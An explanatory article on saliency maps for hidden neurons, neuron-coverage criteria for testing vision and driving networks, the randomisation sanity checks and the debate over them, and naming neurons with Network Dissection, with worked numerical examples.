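# Saliency maps, neuron activation and test coverage in vision networks

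## Neurons, saliency maps and test coverage

A saliency map scores how much each pixel or region of an image affects a chosen quantity in a neural network. The quantity is usually the network's output, such as a class label or a steering angle, but it can also be the activation of a single unit inside the network. Test coverage is an older idea from software engineering. Testers list the things that tests ought to exercise, and coverage is the fraction of that list that a given set of tests does exercise. Since 2017, researchers have applied the idea to neural networks by counting the internal units that a test set activates. If saliency maps can tie units to things in a scene, such as lane markings or glare, then a count of activated units might indicate which scenes the tests contained.

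An error reported in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows why such a count would be useful. The researchers tested networks that compute a steering angle from the view through a windscreen. The networks follow Nvidia's DAVE-2 design and were trained on 101,396 frames, each paired with a human driver's steering angle. They scored above 99.9% on the dataset's test frames, by a measure based on squared steering error. One network correctly steered left for a frame showing a road with a guardrail, but steered right for a slightly darker copy, a turn that would have put a car into the guardrail.

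### From pixels to activations

The computer stores the road picture as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, for example 5 by 5, that slide across the picture. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. If a filter has positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half, the sum is large where a bright surface has a dark one to its right, as it might along the edge of the guardrail, and near zero on even asphalt.

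The sums form a new grid that shows where in the picture the pattern occurs. This grid is called a channel. Here, a neuron in a convolutional layer means a whole channel, since the same filter produces all of it. Its activation can be summarised as a single number, such as the mean or maximum over the grid. The next layer applies its own filters to these channels, so its neurons respond to combinations of patterns. Pei and colleagues describe early layers that detect edges and colours, and late layers that detect noses, wheels and headlights. Layers near the output are often fully connected, which means each neuron is a single number computed from every neuron in the previous layer. The final output of the driving network is the steering angle.

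Every neuron performs its calculation in two steps. The weighted sum, bias included, is its pre-activation. A nonlinear function then turns the pre-activation into the activation, the value that the neuron passes on. The most common such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive values as they are and replaces negative values with zero:

u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … , activation = max(0, u)

The v's are the incoming values, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias. An input that raises u excites the neuron, and one that lowers u suppresses it.

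Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and biases of zero. Let the inputs p₁ and p₂ stand for the brightness of two patches of the road picture, measured from mid-grey, so a negative number means a dark patch. Letters A to F name the six hidden neurons. In both tests below, patch 1 is mid-grey (p₁ = 0). Patch 2 is bright in one test (p₂ = 1) and dark in the other (p₂ = −1).

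| Neuron | Pre-activation | Activation, patch 2 bright | Activation, patch 2 dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4p₁ + p₂ | 1 | 0 (from −1) |
| B | −2p₂ | 0 (from −2) | 2 |
| C | −p₁ + p₂ | 1 | 0 (from −1) |
| D | 2A − 7B + C | 3 | 0 (from −14) |
| E | 3A + 6B − 5C | 0 (from −2) | 12 |
| F | −A + 4B + 9C | 8 | 8 |

### What drives a neuron, and what the neuron drives

A saliency map for neuron C has two entries, one per patch. The simplest choice for each entry is the gradient, which is how fast the activation changes as that input changes. When patch 2 is bright, the map for C is (−1, 1), so brightening patch 1 lowers the neuron's activation and brightening patch 2 raises it. *TANGOS* (2023), a paper on training networks for tabular data, defines this formally. If an input rises by a small amount ε, the neuron's activation changes by about ε times that input's score.

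When patch 2 is bright, neuron B's pre-activation is −2 and its activation is zero. A small change to either patch leaves the activation at zero, so a gradient map of the activation is blank even though patch 2 suppresses the neuron. A map of the pre-activation has the entries (0, −2) and shows the suppression. Finding what suppresses a neuron therefore requires looking before the ReLU or making changes large enough to bring the neuron back above zero.

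The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides saliency methods into those that compute gradients and those that alter or cover parts of the image and record the effect. The chapter covers maps of class scores, but the same division applies to maps of a hidden neuron's activation. The chapter also notes that there is no ground truth for checking a map, which is true for neurons as well. In its example, a network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound". Two methods highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while a third highlighted only the book.

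How active a neuron is and how much it drives the output are different things, but they are easy to confuse. Suppose neuron F is the steering output. When patch 2 is bright, A and C each have an activation of 1, and B is inactive. The weight from A to F is −1 and the weight from C to F is 9, so A contributes −1, C contributes 9, and B contributes nothing, which gives F its value of 8. Someone who looked only at activations would consider A and C equally important and miss that A lowers the output.

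In real networks, a neuron's activation can also differ from its effect on the output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) notes that many papers use a hidden unit's activation, or the product of its activation and gradient, to measure its importance, and proposes a separate measure of a neuron's influence on the prediction. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow the neuroscience terms "receptive field" for a neuron's sensitivity to the input and "projective field" for its effect on the output. They computed how much each channel in ResNet-50, an image classifier, contributed to the highest class score on 50,000 images. In every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, and a highly active channel could inhibit the output. For the class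 "black widow", switching off 2% of the channels, chosen by their contributions, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely unaffected.

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, which documents a library of attribution methods, also makes this distinction. It has separate groups for methods that measure how the input contributes to the output, how a layer's neurons contribute to the output, and how the input contributes to a single neuron's activation. For the road picture, a map of the last kind might highlight the guardrail for some neuron without showing whether that neuron turns the wheel left, right or not at all. A map of the steering angle might also highlight the guardrail, but it wouldn't identify the neurons through which the guardrail affected the angle.

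### Why testers count coverage

A program of any size accepts far more inputs than anyone can run, so testers need a rule for when to stop. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software, describes coverage as such a rule. A coverage criterion defines what the tests must exercise, and the percentage achieved shows how far testing has progressed.

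Statement coverage requires that every executable statement run at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program should brake if there is an obstacle ahead or the traffic light is red, but the programmer typed "and" instead of "or". A single test with both an obstacle and a red light runs the braking statement in either version, so tests can achieve full statement coverage without revealing the error. MC/DC needs three tests for this decision: obstacle only, red light only, and neither. The first two reveal the error because the faulty program does not brake.

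Testing every combination of conditions would be more thorough still, but a decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations. In an exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues with 36 inputs, testing them all at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years. MC/DC needs a minimum of n + 1 tests, or 37 here. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, explain that the criterion grew out of the need to test complex logical expressions in safety-critical applications.

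Hayhurst and colleagues insist that testers should write tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer never implemented, because missing code does not show up as uncovered.

### Neuron coverage and the scenes it leaves out

For a neural network, counting statements is close to useless. The same few lines of code multiply and add for every picture, and what the network has learned sits in its weights. Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly picked frames ran 100% of the code lines of each driving network. They proposed to count neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the fraction of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

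coverage(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of all neurons)

T is the test set, and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all" inputs, but its text and experiments use "at least one"; Sun and colleagues give the intended form. In an example with eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. On the driving networks, the ten frames that ran all the code covered only 2.5 to 3.9% of the neurons.

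These percentages depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated and on how its output is scaled. A higher threshold lowers the percentage for the same tests. For the driving figures, the researchers used a threshold of 0.75 and, where layers differed in range, rescaled the outputs within each layer to run from 0 to 1. After this rescaling, the strongest neuron in a layer has a value of 1 for any image, so it counts as activated even if its raw response is weak.

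The larger problem is that tests can reach full neuron coverage and still leave some of the network's behaviour untested, as in the six-neuron network. With a threshold of zero, the bright test activates A, C, D and F, and the dark test activates B, E and F, so the two tests together reach 100% neuron coverage. Yet both hold patch 1 at mid-grey, so that part of the road never varies. They also never activate A and B together, although a slightly bright patch 1 with a slightly dark patch 2 (0.1 and −0.1) would. Large networks are harder to cover than this one, but Sun and colleagues make the same objection to neuron coverage in general, because a few training images can be enough to reach 100%.

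Pei and colleagues themselves describe a missed combination of this kind. If one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, ordinary test pictures will activate each of them but hardly ever both at once, so a network that mistakes a clown's red nose for part of a car will pass. The same problem arises with the road picture if the test set contains a guardrail in daylight and an empty road at dusk. Neurons for "guardrail" and "low light", if the network has them, both count as covered, even though no test picture shows a guardrail in low light. Ten features that can each be present or absent have 1,024 possible combinations, and neuron coverage can reach 100% when the test set includes only a handful of them.

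Sun and colleagues partly address this with criteria modelled on MC/DC. One criterion requires a pair of inputs between which a single neuron switches on or off, the other neurons in its layer keep their on-off states, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result. These criteria are more demanding, but they are still defined over the network's neurons. A kind of scene for which the network has learned no feature therefore adds nothing to what must be tested, just as an unimplemented requirement adds no statements to a program.

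### Three links from a picture to a fault

Treating neuron coverage as scene coverage relies on three links, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. From image region to neuron. A saliency map marks the guardrail for some neuron. The claim is that the guardrail really raises or lowers that neuron's pre-activation, which one can check by covering or darkening the rail and measuring what happens.
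2. From neuron to named feature. A neuron that responds to the guardrail in one frame may respond to any long bright edge, kerbs and lane markings included. "Guardrail" is a scene feature, something a person can name in the picture, while the pattern that the neuron responds to is a learned feature, and the two need not match. *DeepXplore* is in two minds here. It defends neuron coverage on the ground that each neuron tends to extract its own specific feature, and concedes in a footnote that one cannot always assign a neuron to a particular object or property.
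3. From feature combinations to faults found. Even with reliable names, a test set that exercises more combinations is useful only if it exposes more wrong outputs than another set that cost as much to build. Exercising "guardrail in low light" also finds nothing unless somebody, or some second network, supplies the correct steering angle for comparison.

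## Occlusion and gradient experiments on what excites or suppresses a neuron

Researchers have several ways to check whether an image region raises or lowers a neuron's pre-activation, and the basic ones date from 2013 and 2014. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used deconvolution, which traces an activation back to the pixels, together with occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how the activation changes. They trained an image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, each belonging to one of 1,000 classes.

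### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

After some of its convolutional layers, this network has a pooling step, which shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest value from each 3-by-3 block of the grid. Deconvolution works through the same operations in reverse.

1. Run the image forward through the network. At every pooling step, record which position in each block held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
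2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool, which means putting each value back at the position that its switch recorded.
4. Rectify, which means setting negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value over the positions in the layer below that fed into it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the values reach the pixels.

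The result looks like a small piece of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. Some of that resemblance comes from the switches, which are specific to the photograph.

For each channel they examined, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation photographs and projected each one separately back to pixel space. Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colours. Layer 3 had channels for textures such as mesh and for text, layer 4 for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 for whole objects such as keyboards. For one layer-5 channel, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects, so a label based on the patches alone would probably have been wrong.

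However, choosing images this way reveals little about suppression, because the photographs that activate a neuron most are likely to be ones in which any suppressor is weak or absent. If shadow suppresses a lane-stripe neuron, its nine strongest responses will mostly come from sunlit roads, and someone looking at those images would not learn that shadow affects it. Even if a suppressor were present, step 4 would remove its negative contribution.

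### Covering parts of the image

A projection doesn't change the image, so it can't show on its own that the activation depends on the highlighted region. In their occlusion experiment, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded, at each position, the total activation of one layer-5 channel, the probability of the correct class, and the label with the highest predicted probability. They used the channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

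In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, this channel responded to the dog's face. Covering the face lowered the channel's activation and the probability of "pomeranian", and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus found that activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection, and they took this as validation of their projections in general. The evidence is good for the channels they tested, but it covers only excitation, and they show only three photographs, with one strongly active channel for each.

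In the other two photographs, the strongest channel and the class probability depended on different regions. In one, the channel responded to text on a car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the other, the channel responded to people's faces, while the class probability depended on a dog.

A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring suppression. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five frontal photographs of dogs and recorded whether each value in a layer rose or fell. A rise means the covered part had been holding the value down. They scored how often the direction of change differed between photographs, with a lower score meaning more agreement. In layer 5, the score was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, against 0.107 for random parts of the dog, so covering the same part tended to push the same values in the same direction. In layer 7,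 the difference almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073). The score combines rises and falls, though, so it does not identify which values the eyes suppressed.

### Gradient maps

Occlusion needs a new run through the network for every position of the square. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed a map that takes a single backward pass. Close to a given image I₀, a straight-line formula approximates the class score S:

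S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is the gradient for one pixel value. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes them all in one backward pass. For a hidden neuron, the backward pass starts at that neuron's activation or pre-activation instead of the class score, so the layers above it do not affect the result.

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, boxes based on the maps had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had used object locations in training. So the maps carry information about where an object is, even though the network had learned only from class labels. The test used class scores, so it provides no direct evidence about hidden neurons.

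Their maps show the absolute value of each gradient or, in colour images, the largest of the three absolute values at each pixel. This is enough to find an object, but it removes the gradient's sign, so a map for a neuron shows pixels that excite it and pixels that suppress it in the same way.

### A neuron switched off by a shadow

Suppose a driving network contains a neuron with the pre-activation

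z = 2s − 3g − 0.5

Here s and g are the activations of two earlier neurons: s responds to lane-stripe contrast and g to shadow. In a picture of a clear stripe in the shade of a tree, s = 1 and g = 0.6. Then z = 2 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the ReLU turns this into an activation of 0. The table compares several measures of how the stripe and the shadow affect the neuron. "Removal" means setting s or g to zero and leaving the other unchanged.

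| Measurement | Stripe | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the activation | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of z | 2 | −3 |
| Absolute gradient of z | 2 | 3 |
| Change in the activation after removal | 0 | +1.5 |
| Change in z after removal | −2 | +1.8 |

As with neuron B in the six-neuron network, the suppression appears in the gradient of z but not in the gradient of the activation. Removing the shadow confirms the suppression, since z and the activation both rise to 1.5. Lightening the shadow slightly would not have been enough, because z is still −0.15 at g = 0.55 and the neuron becomes active only once g falls below 0.5.

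Gradients and removals also measure different things. The shadow has the larger effect per unit (3 against 2), but removing the stripe changes z slightly more (2 against 1.8) because the picture contains less shadow than stripe on these scales.

Occlusion can also miss relevant regions if the tester records only the activation. If the neuron is already inactive, covering the stripe leaves it inactive, so the stripe seems irrelevant. Several suppressors can also hide each other's effects. Suppose glare lowers z by another 1.8, to −2.1. Removing either the shadow or the glare raises z only to −0.3, so the activation stays at zero. A tester who covers one region at a time will therefore find neither suppressor from the activation, but will find both by recording z, which rises by 1.8 each time.

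Another common method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs. Whether it reveals the suppressor depends on the baseline. If the baseline has neither stripe nor shadow, z stays below zero along the whole path, so the result for the activation is again zero. If the baseline has the stripe but no shadow, the neuron starts at 1.5 and switches off along the path, and the method assigns −1.5 to the shadow.

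None of these measurements reveals a suppressor that is missing from the picture. On a sunlit road, the shadow neuron is inactive, and its own ReLU blocks the gradient from reaching the pixels. To find suppressors, a tester could collect pictures that contain a clear stripe but leave the neuron inactive, compute signed gradients of z, and remove the regions with negative scores to see if z rises.

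### Why guided backpropagation hides suppressors

Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution and the gradient differ only in how they treat ReLUs in the backward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network with no pooling and therefore no switches. Deconvolution produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the network's higher layers, so they combined the two ReLU rules and called the result guided backpropagation.

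*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compares the three rules. R is the signal that reaches a ReLU from above, and u is the neuron's pre-activation. Each rule either passes R on or replaces it with zero. The last two columns are for a backward pass that starts at z in the shaded picture, where the stripe and shadow neurons are both active.

| Method | Passes R on if | Stripe neuron | Shadow neuron |
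|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | u > 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | u > 0 and R > 0 | 2 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation sets the −3 to zero at the shadow neuron, so the shadow's pixels receive nothing along this route. Springenberg and colleagues block negative gradients deliberately. They explain that these gradients belong to neurons that lower the activation they want to visualise, and that blocking them gives cleaner pictures. They also note that the result is not a true gradient. Guided backpropagation still drops the shadow if we start from z instead of the activation and choose a picture in which the neuron is active, such as the one at g = 0.2, where z is 0.9.

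The rule also hides some regions that excite the neuron. Suppose a street lamp lowers g, with a gradient of −0.5. Less shadow raises z, so the lamp excites the lane-stripe neuron, and the ordinary gradient is (−3) × (−0.5) = 1.5. Guided backpropagation discards the −3 before it reaches the lamp, so the lamp gets zero. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, states that in general a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the neuron through active units with positive derivatives at every step.

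Guided maps can still contain negative pixel values because no ReLU lies between the first layer's filters and the pixels. A negative value may mean only that darkening the pixel would strengthen an edge that excites the neuron, not that the pixel suppresses the neuron.

### Testing maps by randomising the network

Guided maps look convincing partly because they are sharp. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether such maps depend at all on what the network has learned. If a map hardly changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights, it can't explain what the learned weights do.

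"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The model test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. One version randomises the layers cumulatively from the output down until the whole network is random, which took 17 steps in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Another randomises one layer at a time and keeps the rest. The data test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. This network has to memorise its answers, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a map reflects the relation between images and labels, it should look quite different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

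The comparison used rank correlation, computed once with signed scores and once with absolute values, and two measures of similarity in visual structure. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps order the pixels, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. In the model test, the maps from these two methods stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of weights were randomized, and the correlation of absolute values stayed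 high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The outline of such a map can therefore remain even when its division into exciting and suppressing regions has become meaningless. A method can also pass both tests without showing suppressors. Grad-CAM passes both, but its last step sets negative values to zero, so its map omits regions that lower the score.

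Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without any trained model. They also analyse a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearest ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same across a uniform surface and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) similarly concludes that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly recover the image in a way unrelated to the network's decisions.

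*When Explanations Lie* (2019) examines other methods that alter the backward pass. Going back through a layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix, and for many of these methods the product over many layers approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern, so the map looks the same whichever output it is supposed to explain, apart from its strength and sign. Of the modified methods tested, only DeepLIFT, which uses differences from a reference input, avoided this.

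If the maps of a lane-stripe neuron and a shadow neuron look alike on the same picture, neither map identifies what its neuron responds to. Adebayo and colleagues mention that Mahendran and Vedaldi had earlier found this problem in some backpropagation methods. Comparing maps of different neurons on one image is therefore a useful addition to the randomisation tests. The model randomisation test also needs to be adapted for hidden neurons, because Adebayo and colleagues applied it to class scores. For a hidden neuron, the test has to randomise the neuron's own weights and the layers below it. Randomising the layers above cannot change the neuron's activation, so a correct map should stay the same.

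### Objections to the randomisation tests

Several replies accept that a map should depend on the model but dispute the verdicts on particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a method can fail because of the images chosen. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A good map of a trained network highlights the digit, but a map of a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight.

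They therefore built tasks in which the correct region was known. In one, each image placed objects from two groups of ImageNet classes side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. Maps of a random network highlighted both objects. After training, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso, so guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But the examples show only that it finds the evidence for a label, and it could still hide the evidence against it.

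*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that a small change to a method could also reverse its result on the sanity checks. The change compares the gradients of all the class scores and sets a pixel to zero if the comparison shows it is irrelevant to the chosen label. With this change, the product of gradient and input passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared randomisation with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each map, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred patches and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient under randomisation but clearly better under occlusion. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output value backward through the layers,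 also did well under occlusion.

Binder and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that noisy maps score well on the similarity measure. A map of random dots does not resemble another such map, so it gets an ideal score even though it explains nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are similarly noisy, and that alone can make them look sensitive to the model.

The other explanation is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the trained lower layers barely respond to a lake surface, no random weights above them can make the lake important. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem about two equally large groups of neurons with random weights, where one group's activations are at least three times as strong as the other's. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution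 exceeds it with a probability of at most about 10%. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure after randomisation. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) reports saliency maps for a detector with a convolutional part followed by a transformer, which combines information from the different camera views. When both parts had random weights, the maps were meaningless. When only the convolutional part was trained, they were very noisy but still had some highlights on relevant objects.

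Binder and colleagues' comparison covers up the regions with the highest scores and rates a map higher the more the prediction falls, so it tests how well the map finds regions that raise the output. It does not penalize a method for leaving out regions that lower the output, so it does not show how well the method finds suppressors.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation test, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative in practice. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and acknowledges the shortcomings of randomising from the top. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats methods' failures on the test as part of a wider statistical fragility. It also cites a proof that no attribution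 method can satisfy certain intuitive requirements across broad classes of models, so there may be no method that is right for every network.

The result of a randomisation test can also depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a classifier of medical images that produces its own maps. After complete randomisation, the overlap between the top 10% of patches in the new and original maps was 0.109, about what one would expect by chance. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means that the values are in the same proportions, and that score alone would suggest a clear failure. Smooth maps without negative values can score high on cosine similarity even when they emphasise different places.

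*Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar conflict on 565 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP divide an image into patches of similar pixels and vary the patches to see how the output changes. On two of the networks, their maps before and after randomisation had a structural similarity of about 0.86, although the ranking of the pixels changed a great deal. The patch borders come from the image, so they don't depend on what the network has learned.

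A saliency map can resemble an edge detector's output and still depend on the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces maps that can look like edge drawings. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the maps from before and after completely randomising the model had a correlation of only 0.278.

A result in *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases, shows that interpretation is difficult even when the measure stays the same. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. On 40 images of apple plants, its maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the classifier and the last feature block were randomised. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of the map. But when the whole network was randomised, the correlation was only 0.26, although the images and their edges were the same. The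 lower layers, which were still trained when the correlation was 0.81, seem at least as good an explanation, and Binder and colleagues describe this effect.

Hardly anyone in this dispute defends a map that stays the same when the whole network is random. Researchers disagree about partial changes, how to measure them, and whether they help show which method is better. They still dispute whether guided backpropagation can find the evidence for an output. But it is unsuitable for finding suppressors on any of these views, because its rule removes them before any test.

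### The patch is part of the new image

Binder and colleagues consider occlusion the more relevant test because it is done on the trained network instead of a scrambled one. They concede that it has faults too. A covered image is no longer a plausible photograph, and different fillings give different measurements. The neuron also responds to the patch's own brightness, texture and borders.

The shaded lane stripe shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a tester covers the shadow with a black patch, and the shadow neuron responds as it would to an even deeper shadow, so g rises from 0.6 to 1. Then z falls to −1.5, the activation stays at zero, and the shadow seems to have suppressed nothing. A light grey patch might remove the shadow but create a bright border beside the stripe. If that raises s from 1 to 1.3, z becomes 2.1 instead of 1.5, and 0.6 of the increase comes from the patch. Binder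 and colleagues chose a blurred copy because it avoids hard contrasts. But blurring removes texture and largely keeps the colours, so a broad shadow would remain almost unchanged.

Zeiler and Fergus moved the same grey square over the whole photograph, which partly controls for the effect of the square itself. If activation falls only when the square covers the dog's face, the square's presence alone is an unlikely cause. The control is weaker for suppression, because a grey square makes a stronger border on a dark shadow than on lighter asphalt. A rise in activation that occurs only over the shadow could still come from the border.

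*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, reviews the same problem in tests of whole maps. Filling regions with a fixed value can distort the results, so researchers developed fillings that look more like ordinary image content. Patch size also matters. Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by retraining the network on the altered images, and several methods then did little better than a random ranking of the pixels. Retraining makes the patches familiar to the network, but it also produces a different network, so it cannot show what drove a particular neuron in the original one.

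For a single neuron, a tester can at least try several fillings, put the same patch on a similar stretch of road without the shadow, and record z each time. An effect that appears with only one filling probably comes from the filling. The tester can also avoid the patch by comparing two recordings of the same road, one with the shadow and one without, but the light will usually have changed elsewhere in the scene too.

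## Network Dissection and SemanticLens: naming the feature a neuron responds to

Occlusion and gradient maps show what affects a neuron's activation in one picture. Calling it a "guardrail neuron" also implies that guardrails activate it in pictures nobody has examined, and that other things mostly don't. A coverage figure for scenes depends on this being true, because a tester who uses the neuron to detect guardrails will not check every picture by eye.

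In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) name the feature a neuron responds to by scoring how well the region where the neuron is active matches outlines of known things. This treats each neuron as if it outlined one kind of thing.

### Comparing active regions with outlines

The outlines come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues built from five existing image collections. It covers 1,197 concepts (objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours), each with at least 10 sample images. Most labels mark the concept pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for one neuron has five steps.

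1. Run every Broden picture through the network and store the neuron's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold T that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of grid positions over the whole dataset. Each neuron gets its own T.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the picture and mark the pixels where the value reaches T. They form the active region.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the active region and the concept's outline, and the pixels that lie in at least one of them. Add up each count over the pictures and divide the first total by the second.
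5. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

Suppose the dataset consists of two road pictures of 40 by 30 pixels, or 2,400 pixels in total. The threshold then leaves 12 pixels active. In picture 1, the neuron is active mostly on a sunlit lane stripe. In picture 2, the stripe is in shade, and the neuron is active on a pale repair seam in the asphalt instead.

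| | Active pixels | Stripe pixels | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Picture 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 6 | 22 |

The IoU for "lane stripe" is 6/22, or 0.27, so the neuron gets that name even though half of its active pixels are outside the stripe. An overlap of two pixels would have been enough, since it gives an IoU of 2/26, or 0.08.

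Now suppose the road surface fills 300 pixels of each picture and contains all 12 active pixels. The IoU for "road" is 12/600, or 0.02, which is too low for the neuron to be named. No neuron could score higher for "road" on these pictures, because the threshold leaves each one only 12 active pixels. With a threshold of 0.5%, a concept that fills more than an eighth of all the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04. Pictures from a dashboard camera are largely road and sky, so anyone applying the method to them would have to change the threshold first.

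In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a looser threshold, the top 1%, and had a second network draw the outlines for 1,825 concepts. They examined VGG-16, a convolutional network they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 different object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some of these concepts, such as "airplane", matched more than one neuron.

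### How well the names hold up

The longer version of the 2017 study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), compares the names with human judgement. Paid raters saw 15 images for each neuron of AlexNet, an older network that here classified scenes, with the most active regions highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, people found a valid description for 194 of the 256 neurons, and 114 of the descriptions were of objects. For these neurons, a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the names from Network Dissection. In the first layer, where most of the describable neurons responded to colours, the figures were 82% and 37%. Network Dissection gave the name "crosswalk" to one neuron that people had described as "horizontal lines", which is a serious difference for a driving test set.

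Earlier work had found random mixtures of neurons just as meaningful to look at as single neurons, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether single neurons match named concepts any better. They rotated a layer, which replaces its 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, which shows that the single neurons did match concepts better. Accuracy hardly depended on this match. When the researchers retrained the upper layers, accuracy was 51.9% with the original neurons and 51.7% with the mixtures. Good steering is therefore no evidence that a driving network's neurons match named concepts.

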